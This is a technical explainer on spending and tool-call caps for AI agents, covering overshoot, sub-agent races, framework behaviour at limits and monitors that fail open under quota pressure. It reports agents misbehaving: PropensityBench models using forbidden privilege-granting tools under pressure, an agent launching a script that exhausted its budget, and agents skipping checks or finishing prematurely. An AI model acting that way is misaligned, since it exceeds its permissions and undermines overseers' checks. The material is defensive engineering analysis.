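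The harness can store the idempotency key and reuse it on retries without involving the model. The key matters most when the rate limiter queues requests, because a client that times out too early can't tell whether its request is still waiting. If that request creates an order and has no key, a retry can create a second order.

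## Why do caps on spending and tool calls overshoot or stop work halfway?

Caps overshoot because the harness usually receives the cost of a call only after the call has finished, and because several agents can spend from the same budget before any of their charges are recorded. They stop work halfway because an agent can reach the cap at any point in a task. An agent that hits a rate limit can try again in a minute, but waiting doesn't restore a spent budget.

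### The cliff at the end of a budget

Unlike a CPU quota, a consumable budget has no effect until it runs out. The agent works as fast with $0.31 left as with $10, and once the budget is gone, the harness blocks its next call.

The budget also runs out sooner than early spending suggests, because the harness sends the whole conversation with every request. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the input for $N$ turns comes to

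$$2{,}000\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = 1{,}000\,N(N+1)$$

A cap of 10.1 million tokens therefore allows 100 turns. After 50 turns the agent has used 2.55 million tokens, about a quarter of the cap. At that average rate it would have nearly 150 turns left, but it has only 50. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper. Compaction makes later requests smaller, but *Budget*, Docker's guide to limits in its agent software, says compaction doesn't reset the budget.

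### Alerts, later checks and reservations

Operators enforce spending caps in several ways. An *alert* notifies a person when spending passes some level but doesn't stop any calls. A *check after each call* adds up the charges so far and refuses the next call once they reach the cap. A *reservation* sets aside, before each call, the most that call could cost. If the budget can't cover that amount, the harness refuses the call. Otherwise it makes the call and returns the unused part to the budget.

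Suppose an agent has a cap of $1.00, makes a call every ten seconds and pays $0.30 for each.

| How the operator enforces the cap | Calls made | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| An alert at $0.80, which a person acts on after five minutes | 33 | $9.90 |
| A check after each call | 4 | $1.20 |
| A reservation of $0.60 before each call | 2 | $0.60 |
| Five sub-agents that all check before any charge is on record | 5 | $1.50 |

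With a check after each call, the agent has spent $0.90 after three calls, which is below the cap, so the harness allows a fourth. With reservations, $0.40 remains after two calls, but the harness must set aside $0.60 for the next one. It therefore refuses a third call that would have fitted under the cap. In the last row, all five sub-agents check the total before any of them has spent anything, so each makes one call.

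Let $B$ be the cap and $c$ the most any call can cost. If $n$ agents share the budget and the harness checks only recorded charges, the total stays below $B + nc$, because calls start only while the recorded total is below $B$, and at most $n$ calls run at once. For the five sub-agents, that bound is $2.50. Reservations keep the total at or below $B$ as long as no call costs more than its reservation, but they can leave almost a full reservation unspent.

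Commercial products often accept a small overshoot. For agents that Anthropic hosts, the platform checks the cap between model requests, so a session with a 50-cent cap can end at 53 cents, according to Anthropic's *Session budgets*. The overshoot can be as large as one request for each agent working in parallel within the session. Docker also checks between turns, and its documentation includes a run that stopped at $0.0312 with a cap of $0.0300. Docker advises users to set the limit a little below the amount they can't afford to exceed.

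### When sub-agents race for the same money

Agents can exceed a cap even when every call is checked first, if the check doesn't set aside what the call may use. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a *preflight check*, which rejects a call that would exceed the remaining budget but sets nothing aside, from a *reservation*, which records the call's maximum use before it starts. With only a preflight check, other agents can pass the same check against the same budget before the first call is charged.

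Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with three sub-agents that shared a budget capped at 60 thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 thousandths, and the program estimated 31. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the budget, called the model and then recorded its charge. All three checks passed while the recorded total was still zero, so the sub-agents spent 69 thousandths in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

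In another version, a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money. The first reserved 31, which left 29, so the counter refused the other two. This version never exceeded the cap in 30 runs. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, which made the runs nearly identical, so the results show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice. The faulty version also stayed within the cap whenever the cap covered all three calls, so a developer who tests with a generous budget would never see the fault.

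The locked counter was safe but wasteful, since only one of the three sub-agents did any work. If the other two had waited for the first to return the 8 it had not used, 37 would have been available, enough for a second call.

Another solution is to divide the budget in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a library for agents that hand work to each other, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. The library also has to reject negative allowances. An early version accepted them, so a parent could add five dollars to its own budget by giving a sub-agent minus five dollars. The next version fixed this.

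Dividing a budget among sub-agents can also leave every share too small to use. When Khan split the 60 into three shares of 20, no sub-agent could reserve the 31 it needed, and none made a call. With a cap of 100, each had 33 and all three finished. Docker instead lets agents draw on a shared budget. Its guide explains that if each agent had a full copy of the budget, a run could multiply its spending by starting more sub-agents.

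### Why nobody knows in advance what a call will cost

The price of a call depends on the length of a reply that doesn't exist yet. A safe reservation therefore assumes the longest reply the harness allows:

$$r = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\, m$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token, $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input tokens and $m$ is the maximum reply length. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25. A request with 50,000 input tokens and a maximum reply of 14,000 tokens needs a reservation of $0.25 + $0.35 = $0.60. If the model replies with 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.30.

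Estimating the input adds to the error. Khan's default method estimates it from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly reduced the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to every call. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a five-cent cap, Khan's program served 22 tasks and refused 18, with almost a cent unspent.

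The estimate can be far too low when a model generates hidden reasoning, which the user pays for but never sees. Khan reports that these hidden tokens can total 5 to 50 times the visible reply and that the output limit doesn't always bound them. If the model in the example produced 20 hidden tokens for each of its 2,000 visible ones, they would add $1.00. The call would then cost $1.30, which exceeds both the reservation and the entire $1.00 cap.

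Where the provider's output limit does cover reasoning, a call's cost stays within the reservation, but the limit has to be high enough to leave room for that reasoning. A limit of 60,000 tokens would require a reservation of $1.75, so a $1.00 budget couldn't pay for even one call. Khan recommends that operators first use the provider's own controls on reasoning, such as a maximum number of thinking tokens, and then add a total budget.

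Even the record of past spending can be wrong. If a user cancels a reply partway through, the message that reports its token count may never arrive. Khan also found four bug reports about missing or incorrect usage data in one framework. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the record with the provider's bill after every third call reduced the average overshoot to 23%.

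### Overruns that users have reported

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which agents spent more than their users intended. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a compaction loop.

The full catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 that are feature requests, borderline cases or acknowledgements by developers that their software lacked a working cap. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 entries, followed by poor cost visibility with 22. Growing contexts and excessive storage had 13 each, and another 11 involved sub-agents that multiplied the spending. A minor fault can start a retry loop, and an agent that pays a few cents for each failed attempt can continue all night. Retries in several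 layers multiply the cost.

Poor visibility means the user or the harness can't see what the agent is spending. For example, Docker's software adds nothing to the total for a model with no listed price, so a dollar cap never takes effect for that model. Docker displays a warning and lets the run continue. Anthropic refuses to create a session with a dollar cap if any model in the session has no list price, which is safer when the cap is meant to contain damage.

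The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan, its only author, chose the projects partly because their users had reported budget problems, and the sample excludes closed products such as Cursor. A second person classified the entries independently and mostly agreed on which were bugs or feature requests ($\kappa = 0.84$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement on the mechanisms was only moderate ($\kappa = 0.44$), partly because one incident can involve several of them. Poor visibility was among the categories the two identified reliably, but it is less certain that retry loops were the most common mechanism in the catalogue.

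Khan notes that developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but only after the bugs had cost someone money. These incidents are a reason to set even a rough cap before the first run.

### What agent frameworks do at a cap

Frameworks count different things, and a cap on one doesn't reliably limit another. A limit on model turns doesn't limit tool calls, because the model can request many calls in a single turn, as TanStack's reference page for *maxIterations* warns. It doesn't limit spending either. In Khan's tests, agents with only a limit on steps or turns spent up to 14 times a target of about half a cent.

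The frameworks also differ in what they return when the agent reaches the cap.

| Software | What the cap counts | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | turns | an error, or a message from the developer's own handler |
| LangGraph | steps | an error |
| LangChain | model calls | the run ends, or an error |
| LangChain | tool calls | further calls fail but the model continues; optionally, the run ends or raises an error |
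| Claude Agent SDK | turns or dollars | an error result without a final answer; the session can resume |
| Anthropic's hosted sessions | dollars | the session pauses until someone changes or removes the cap |
| Docker Agent | dollars, tokens or working time | the run ends with a message that names the limit |

An error can hide finished work from the program that started the agent. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding the turn limit raises an exception unless the developer supplies a handler that returns a final message. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports being unable to retrieve the last tool result after this exception, although the agent had apparently done some of the work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, nirgi describes a similar problem and asks how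 to stop an agent early enough to keep its partial answer.

LangGraph, LangChain's lower-level framework, also raises an error at its step limit. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says the limit exists to prevent infinite loops, but its *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* adds that complex programs can reach it in normal operation. A developer who sees the error has to find out which happened before raising the limit, because a higher limit only makes an infinite loop more expensive.

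By default, LangChain blocks tool calls over the limit but lets the agent keep working. If an agent is allowed ten web searches and requests an eleventh, the harness returns an error message for that search, and the model can still write its report from the first ten. This doesn't cap spending by itself, because the model can keep requesting other calls, but an operator can combine it with a limit on model calls.

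Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build agents on Claude Code. When an agent reaches its cap on spending or tool calls, the SDK returns no final text, only the cost and a session identifier, which the developer can use to resume with the earlier conversation intact. Sub-agents' spending counts towards the dollar cap, and when the total reaches the cap, Claude Code stops any sub-agents still running in the background.

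Resuming a session can bypass the cap, however. Anthropic says that the SDK's dollar limit counts only what the current call spends, not what the resumed session had already spent. A script that automatically resumes a $1 session after each budget error could spend $10 in ten attempts without any single call going far over its limit. Anthropic also offers deployments, which start sessions from a saved configuration, and applies a deployment's budget to each session separately. A deployment with a $20 cap that starts a session every hour can spend $480 a day. Docker counts spending across all messages in a session, but a new session gets a new budget.

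### Stopping between two dependent actions

Some stopping points do no harm. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that runs the tests in its first turn, reads the relevant files in its second and fixes the bug in its third. A limit of two turns stops the agent before the fix, so the code is unchanged, though the user has paid for two turns.

The risk is greater once the agent has started to change things. Suppose an agent moves a customer to a new subscription by cancelling the old one and then creating its replacement. If the budget runs out in between, the customer has no service, which is a much worse result than a lower-quality answer. Every call so far succeeded, so the only entry in an error log may be that the agent reached its cap.

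If the budget runs out while an agent is replacing a subscription, the damage depends on the order of the actions. An agent that creates the new subscription first may leave the customer with two, which costs money but doesn't interrupt the service. If a single tool can make both changes together, the budget can't run out between them. The tool's developer has to provide this, because the harness can't make two separate outside services change together.

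A tool-call limit can still stop work halfway when the model requests several calls at once. According to LangChain's reference, the option that ends a run at the limit also skips any other calls waiting from the same model reply. The skipped calls get an explanatory message, which helps whoever resumes the agent, but if one of them would have restarted a server that an earlier call had shut down, the server stays down.

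A reservation doesn't protect the work either, because it covers only the next call. *Agent libOS* points out that if the accounting fails after an agent has acted on an outside service, the harness can't undo the action. It keeps the unresolved reservation on record for a recovery program to handle, and charges the maximum if it can't determine how much the call used.

### Leaving room to finish or undo

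An agent with a checkpoint can continue from it after someone raises the cap. OpenAI lists several outside systems that save an agent's progress this way. Anthropic's hosted sessions keep their history and files when they reach the cap. They reject new tasks but still accept approvals and the results of tools that were already running, which keeps the record accurate. A checkpoint doesn't fix the effects of half-finished work, so the customer whose subscription the agent cancelled has to wait until somebody notices the pause.

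For that situation, the harness needs an undo step. Database engineers have long used a pattern called a *saga*, which splits a long operation into steps and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. Khan proposes sagas for managing budgets across several machines, but the pattern also suits the agent's own work. Before the agent cancels the old subscription, the harness would record how to restore it. Ordinary code should carry out the undo step, because the model can't run once the budget is spent. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone, so the agent should leave them until everything they depend on is complete.

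The harness can also reserve part of the budget for finishing. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system in which one model directs several workers, with periodic reports of the remaining budget. When the budget is nearly used up, the harness instructs the model to finish with its best answer so far. If the model doesn't finish in time, the harness submits the latest worker's output, which may not be the best one.

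The size of this reserve depends on the task. If finishing safely takes up to $k$ calls and each call costs at most $c$, the harness should allow new work only while at least $(k+1)\,c$ remains, enough for one new call and the $k$ calls needed to finish. With a $5.00 cap, calls of up to $0.30 and three calls to finish, new work should stop once the agent has spent more than $3.80. The harness has to recalculate the reserve as the conversation grows, since later calls cost more. It should also restrict the final calls to tools that complete or reverse existing work, or the agent may spend the reserve on something new.

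Limiting the length of the last reply is less reliable. *Concordat* caps each response at the number of tokens left in the budget, which prevents a large overshoot. But if only 200 tokens remain, the reply may break off partway through the summary or tool call meant to finish the job.

Switching to a cheaper model makes the remaining money last longer. At a fifth of the price, the $0.40 left in the first example would pay for six calls at $0.06 instead of one at $0.30. LangChain has a component that switches models after a failure and lists saving money among its uses, but a developer would have to connect it to the budget. The cheaper model usually can't reuse the first model's cached copy of the conversation. It also has to be good enough for the remaining steps, so it is a better choice for writing a summary than for completing a delicate database change.

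A daily allowance turns a cap on total spending into a rate. An agent with $300 a month could receive $10 a day, so a retry loop on the first night would cost about $10 instead of the whole $300, and the agent could continue the next morning. Luo and colleagues release their privacy budget gradually for a similar reason. The allowance has to cover all of the agent's sessions together, since otherwise each new session would come with another allowance.

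A fixed $10 a day would split a $15 task across two days, possibly at a bad moment. The operator can instead let unused money accumulate, up to a maximum of $30 for example. This works like a token bucket, with dollars instead of permits, so an agent that starts with a full $30 can spend up to $30 + 30 × $10 = $330 in 30 days. An operator who can't exceed $300 also needs a monthly cap, or has to reduce the daily amount to $9.

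## Do agents behave better when told how much budget is left?

Agents that can see their remaining budget usually complete more tasks under the same limit. But they are poor at predicting how much of it the rest of a task will use, and many exceed the limit even when shown exactly how much is left, so the harness still has to enforce it.

### Enforced limits and advisory limits

The harness applies an *enforced* limit whether or not the limit appears in the model's context. An *advisory* limit is a number in the context that the model can use to plan its work, and it has no effect if the model ignores it. Operators can use either kind alone or both together.

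Suppose the harness stops a bug-fixing agent after 50 tool calls. If the agent can't see the limit, it works normally until the 50th call and may be cut off just before saving the fix. If it can see that five calls are left, it can save the fix first and use the rest to run the most relevant tests.

The harness can add the remaining budget to the context after every tool call, or offer a tool that returns it. The first method uses a few extra tokens per call, but the model gets the number even if it never calls a tool to check. The model's provider can also supply the number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) receives an update on the space left in its context window after each tool call. AgentCgroup applies the same idea to memory, an incompressible resource, through its error messages.

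### Does a larger budget help an agent that can't see it?

An agent that isn't told its budget benefits from a larger one only if the old one was cutting its work short. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, tested this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take persistent web searching. Raising a hidden cap from 30 searches to 100 increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's average from 13.8 searches to only 14.2. The model usually stopped because it had found a plausible answer or was stuck. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, and the 9% of questions on which the model had hit the lower cap could explain that gain.

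The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many times it has used each tool and how many uses remain. With the tracker and a cap of 10, the same model answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as with a hidden cap of 100. The cost per question fell from 9.9 cents to 6.8.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on bug fixes from SWE-bench, with a single cap on all tool calls.

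| Task | Cap on tool calls | Success, budget hidden | Success, budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Bug fixes | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Bug fixes | 60 | 53.2% | – |
| Bug fixes | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The bug-fixing agent did better with every increase in its hidden cap, because the cap was ending many of its runs. Raising the cap from 30 to 50 calls did not help the customer-service agent, which needed fewer than seven on average.

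Seeing the budget helped most clearly on the bug fixes with a cap of 50. Both versions of the agent made about 46 calls and cost about 19 cents per task, but the one with the tracker fixed 50% more bugs, probably because it submitted more of its fixes before the harness stopped it.

The number itself may not explain all of the gain, because the tracker also comes with advice. In the web-search version, the advice is to send three to five varied queries at once when at least 70% of the budget is left, and a single focused query when less than 30% is left. In the customer-service tests with a cap of 50 calls, agents with the tracker used only about seven, so rationing can hardly explain why they did better. Separating the two effects would require a test with the advice but no number.

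Telling an agent its budget can also encourage it to spend more. Liu and colleagues built a second system that checks each proposed answer and, while budget remains, keeps searching or starts again. With a cap of 100, it answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the basic agent, but it used 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, roughly eleven times the basic agent's cost. An operator who sets a high cap only as a precaution may not want the agent to spend that much.

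### Can agents predict what a task will cost?

To plan well, an agent needs to know how much budget the rest of the task will use, as well as how much is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, bug fixes, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

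The researchers recorded each model working without a budget. They then showed the same model the recording up to each turn, along with the amount used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer that the task was impossible within the budget.

In every environment, each model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little money was left to try a different approach.

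Models that were better at a task weren't always better at predicting its cost. Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its predicted range included the true cost in only 23.1% of cases, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate at which any model's range included the true cost, in any environment, was about 50%.

The predictions could still save money. If the harness had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2 Instant. Some of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points across the five models. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn. They were also close to zero on the search questions, where most runs were short.

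When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy in judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost estimates improved much less, and even after further training, the ranges it gave contained the true cost only 47% of the time. For now, a harness can make better use of a model's judgement about whether to continue than of its cost estimates.

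### Overspending with the number in view

Planning is much easier when every action has a known price. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions, a total budget of $10,000 and a price per web search that was fixed within each test but varied between tests. One version of the prompt included the number of searches left. At $25 per search, the budget covered 400 searches, so after 100 searches this prompt showed 300. The other version gave only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far. Models could keep searching after the money ran out.

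When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly responded to the price. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, none controlled its spending. An operator should therefore have the harness calculate the remaining budget and show it to the model.

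The models also often used their searches on questions where searching helped little. A small classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations was usually better at selecting which questions to search for. When Gemma 3 27B could search for only 40% of the questions in one task, using the classifier to select them raised the model's accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.71.

These open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, are well behind the current frontier, but much stronger models also mismanage their budgets. In *Agent in a Bottle*, ten models, including Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, had to process millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens and ten hours per run. The agents could check their remaining tokens and time at any point and were told in their instructions that the harness would end the run at either limit. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs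 hit the token limit, and eight of those ended without the required output file.

Four of the eight runs without output were by GPT 5.6 Sol. In one run, a summary of its reasoning included a remark about monitoring the budget. The agent then started a script that sent thousands of examples to the model's API, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

The researchers repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the weak results in the benchmark had other causes. In 48 of the original 60 runs, the agent's solution was clearly less accurate than the same model answering items one at a time, and removing the cutoff only reduced that number to 47. All the agents had access to the budget tools, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without them.

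### Training agents to keep to a budget

Training can make agents respond to a budget much more reliably. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The agents wrote code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19%. The larger model also exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs.

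Agents trained with rewards only for success at the task were prone to overspending, so the researchers compared ten rewards that depended on the budget. Two of the simplest differ only in how they treat overspending.

| Outcome | No reward for overspending | Penalty for overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within budget | 1 | 1 |
| Failed within budget | 0 | 0 |
| Solved over budget | 0 | −1 |
| Failed over budget | 0 | −1 |

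An agent that is about to run out of budget loses nothing by carrying on under the first scheme, because it scores zero either way, but under the second, the penalty makes giving up the better choice. Agents trained with the penalty generally kept to their budgets most often, but they solved fewer tasks. Across all the tests, their rate of success within budget was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points for agents trained without the penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

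Some of the trained agents also combined more API calls in each step when they had fewer steps to use. The prompt advised every agent to combine calls. Under three of the budget-based rewards, agents averaged about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step whatever their budget. Combining calls is a good way to adapt to a tight limit because it lets an agent do the same work in fewer steps.

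The improvement carried over to budget sizes the agents had not seen in training and, for step budgets, to a different benchmark. No method made the agents keep to every budget. Stopping training runs at the limit worked less well than letting them continue without a reward, probably because agents in the longer runs could learn from what they did after overspending.

### Does scarcity make agents cut corners?

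Pressure can make agents take actions they have been warned against, but the main evidence comes from an artificial situation. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents two tools that could each complete a task, one safe and one forbidden. In one scenario, an agent needs access to log files, and the forbidden tool provides that access by giving the agent privileges it shouldn't have. The agent's instructions include a warning about the consequences of using that tool.

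The safe tool always returned an error, described as a fault in the system behind the tool. The researchers then sent the agent a series of increasingly forceful messages from increasingly senior people. The messages in each test applied one of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money and a lack of resources. A run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. The benchmark has 5,874 such tasks, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves.

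Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79% of tasks, the worst result among the four models the paper compares in detail. OpenAI's o3 did best, but all four used the tool more often under pressure than without it. OpenAI's o4-mini used forbidden tools more often when their names sounded harmless (59.3% of tasks) than when they sounded harmful (15.8%), although the descriptions and warnings were the same.

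These figures don't measure what an agent does when it sees its budget running low. In PropensityBench, the agent could finish the task only by using the forbidden tool, whereas an agent that is short of tokens can often finish safely with a less thorough result. The pressure also came from people demanding results, which may affect a model differently from seeing its remaining budget fall. The four models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

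The more ordinary risk is that an agent skips its own checks to stay within budget. The Budget Tracker encourages this by advising an agent with less than 30% of its budget left to verify a single critical fact or give its final answer. That is sensible for a trivia question, but a coding agent that follows the same principle might run one test instead of the whole suite. Liu and colleagues scored only the final results, so their experiments don't show whether the agents tested their work less.

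*Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. This is an engineering team's observation, without published counts, but it suggests that the effect varies between models.

An agent can finish early even when it has plenty of budget left. In one run of *Agent in a Bottle*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite submitted 49 answers for a file with millions of entries while it still had 99% of its tokens. It had opened only the first 49 lines and ignored a notice that there were more. To show that a low budget caused an early finish, an operator would have to run the same task again, show the agent a larger budget, and see whether it kept working.

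### How to combine a visible budget with an enforced one

Showing an agent its budget makes it degrade gracefully when it has a cheaper way to do the work and can deliver something useful before the money runs out. A research agent, for example, can write its report from ten sources instead of thirty. An agent moving a database can't usefully stop halfway, so it needs to know before it starts whether the budget is large enough. *BAGEN* suggests that the agent's own estimate of the cost will probably be too low.

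Even a model that tries to stay within its budget can exceed it, because it sees how much is left only between its own actions. Once GPT 5.6 Sol had started its script, the script could keep using the budget without any further decision by the model. The harness can prevent this by counting the API calls that scripts make and giving each script its own allowance.

The displayed budget can be lower than the enforced one, so that the agent has money left to finish its work. In the earlier example, where the agent has a $5.00 cap and should start no new work after spending $3.80, the harness could display a budget of $3.80 and hold back $1.20. If the agent tends to finish early, a lower displayed budget could make it finish even earlier, so the operator should compare its work with each budget displayed. The operator should also specify which checks the agent must complete regardless of budget,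 and include their cost in the amount held back.

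## What happens to safety checks when resources run short?

Safety checks draw on the same limited resources as the agent's work, and approvals also take a person's time. When a shortage keeps a check from running, the system either fails open and lets the agent's action through, or fails closed and blocks it. A rule lost in compaction in effect fails open, because the agent carries on without it. Some designers don't choose in advance how a check will fail and only find out during an outage.

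### When an agent and its monitor share a quota

Suppose a company runs several coding agents, and a monitor built on a second model must check each command before the harness runs it. The agents and the monitor share an API quota of 60 requests per minute. On a quiet day, the agents make 20 requests per minute. Each reply contains one command, so the monitor also makes 20 requests per minute. The total of 40 is within the quota, so the monitor can check every command.

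On a busy day, the agents try to make 80 requests per minute. Assume the provider refuses half of all requests, including the monitor's, and none are retried. The agents get 40 replies, each containing one command. The monitor sends 40 requests to check those commands and gets 20 answers. If the monitor fails open, the harness runs 40 commands per minute, 20 of them unchecked. If it fails closed, the harness runs only 20, the same as on the quiet day, and the company has paid for 20 replies it can't use.

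The monitor fails only when the agents are busiest, so a test on a quiet day would find nothing wrong. The agents may be busy because they have more work, but it may also be because one of them is stuck in a loop, which is when a check would be most useful. Token limits can cause the same problem sooner, because a monitor that reads the agent's whole conversation before each decision uses about as many input tokens as the agent.

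### How Linux handles a log that can't keep up

Linux can record security-related events, such as a program opening a protected file. The kernel puts each record in a queue, and a separate program, the audit daemon, moves the records to disk. If records arrive faster than the daemon can move them, the queue fills.

The kernel's audit queue holds 64 records by default, according to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that configures auditing. Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that bursts of activity can overrun it. When the queue is full, the kernel makes the program that caused the event wait, by default for up to 60 seconds. Woodhouse (2005) introduced this wait in *AUDIT*. Before that, the kernel discarded the record immediately.

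Suppose an agent's build produces 50,000 records at 10,000 per second, and the daemon can write 2,000 per second. The queue gains 8,000 records per second, so its 64 places fill in 8 milliseconds. With the wait, the build slows to the daemon's speed and takes 25 seconds instead of five, but the log is complete. If the operator sets the wait to zero, the build finishes in five seconds, but the log loses about 40,000 records. A queue of 8,192 places would take about a second to fill, which is enough for a short burst but not for this build.

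The kernel exempts the audit daemon from the wait. The daemon has to empty the queue, so making it wait for space would leave everything stuck, according to a comment in a kernel change by Paul Moore. The wait also has to end at some point. Khlebnikov, in *audit*, fixed a bug that made programs wait forever, rather than just slow down, if the daemon couldn't handle the backlog.

If the queue is still full when the wait ends, the kernel follows one of three settings. *audit_set_failure(3)*, another manual page, gives their effects:

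| Setting | What the kernel does | Does work continue? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, silent | skips the record and reports nothing | yes |
| 1, print (the default) | writes to the general system log | yes |
| 2, panic | halts the machine | no |

The first two settings fail open and the third fails closed. The manual suggests the third for secure environments. That setting is drastic on a machine that runs many agents, because one agent's build could generate enough audit records to stop them all, and agents whose transcripts are stored only on that machine may lose work. With either of the other settings, operators should watch the kernel's counter of discarded records so that they at least know when the log has gaps.

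In *What constitutes -f failure?*, Grubb (2013) told a user that the -f setting applies only to the kernel and that the daemon has its own settings for errors. An operator who chooses panic but forgets the daemon's settings may still lose records when the disk fills.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets each organisation decide how its systems respond when logging fails. Control AU-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires the organisation to alert named people within a set time and to decide what else to do. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system, and stopping logging. The organisation may also choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

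One optional addition to AU-5 requires a warning to staff when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity. Another requires the system to reject or delay network traffic when the log can't hold the records that traffic would generate. A third requires all or part of the system to shut down, or to run with limited functions, when logging fails and no backup log is available. NIST accepts a backup that records only part of what the main log does, since it may be needed only briefly. csf.tools' *AU-5* lists just the basic control for systems in the low and moderate security categories, so organisations that follow those baselines need an alert and a plan but don't have to slow or stop anything.

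### Checks that time out

Kubernetes lets operators add a check that runs before it makes a change to a cluster, such as starting a container or granting a permission. The server that receives the request sends it to another program, an *admission webhook*, and waits for an answer. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a default wait of ten seconds, which operators can change to anywhere from one to 30. If no answer arrives in time, Kubernetes rejects the request when `failurePolicy` is set to "Fail", the default, and lets it through when it is set to "Ignore".

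A check that hangs slows an agent under either setting. If an agent makes 30 changes one after another and each check times out after ten seconds, the agent loses five minutes, even if Kubernetes then allows every change. A two-second timeout would reduce this to one minute, but it would also cut off slow checks that were about to finish.

In the documentation's example, the check that covers most requests to create or update something fails open, while the check on permission changes fails closed. The first check skips requests from the cluster's own machines to reduce its load, and a test that uses more resources runs only for permission changes. People with the "breakglass" permission can bypass the second check, so an operator who copies this design shouldn't give that permission to an agent.

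Kubernetes counts requests that a check rejected separately from requests that were blocked because the check itself failed. If blocked requests rise while rejections stay flat, the check probably needs more capacity. Operators should also test what happens when a check times out, because the setting that controls this may not work as documented. In Red Hat's *OCPBUGS 37211*, a customer reported that a check set to "Ignore" failures still produced an error when it timed out.

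Microsoft chose to fail open for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. If the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. The filter runs classifiers on both the prompt and the reply to detect content such as violence or hate. It can also look for instructions hidden in documents, a particular concern for agents that read email or web pages.

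It is easy to overlook that the filter didn't run. A prompt that the filter blocks returns HTTP status 400, an error, but when the filter doesn't run, the reply has status 200, the code for success, and a normal reason for ending. The only sign is an error message in the filter results that reads "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

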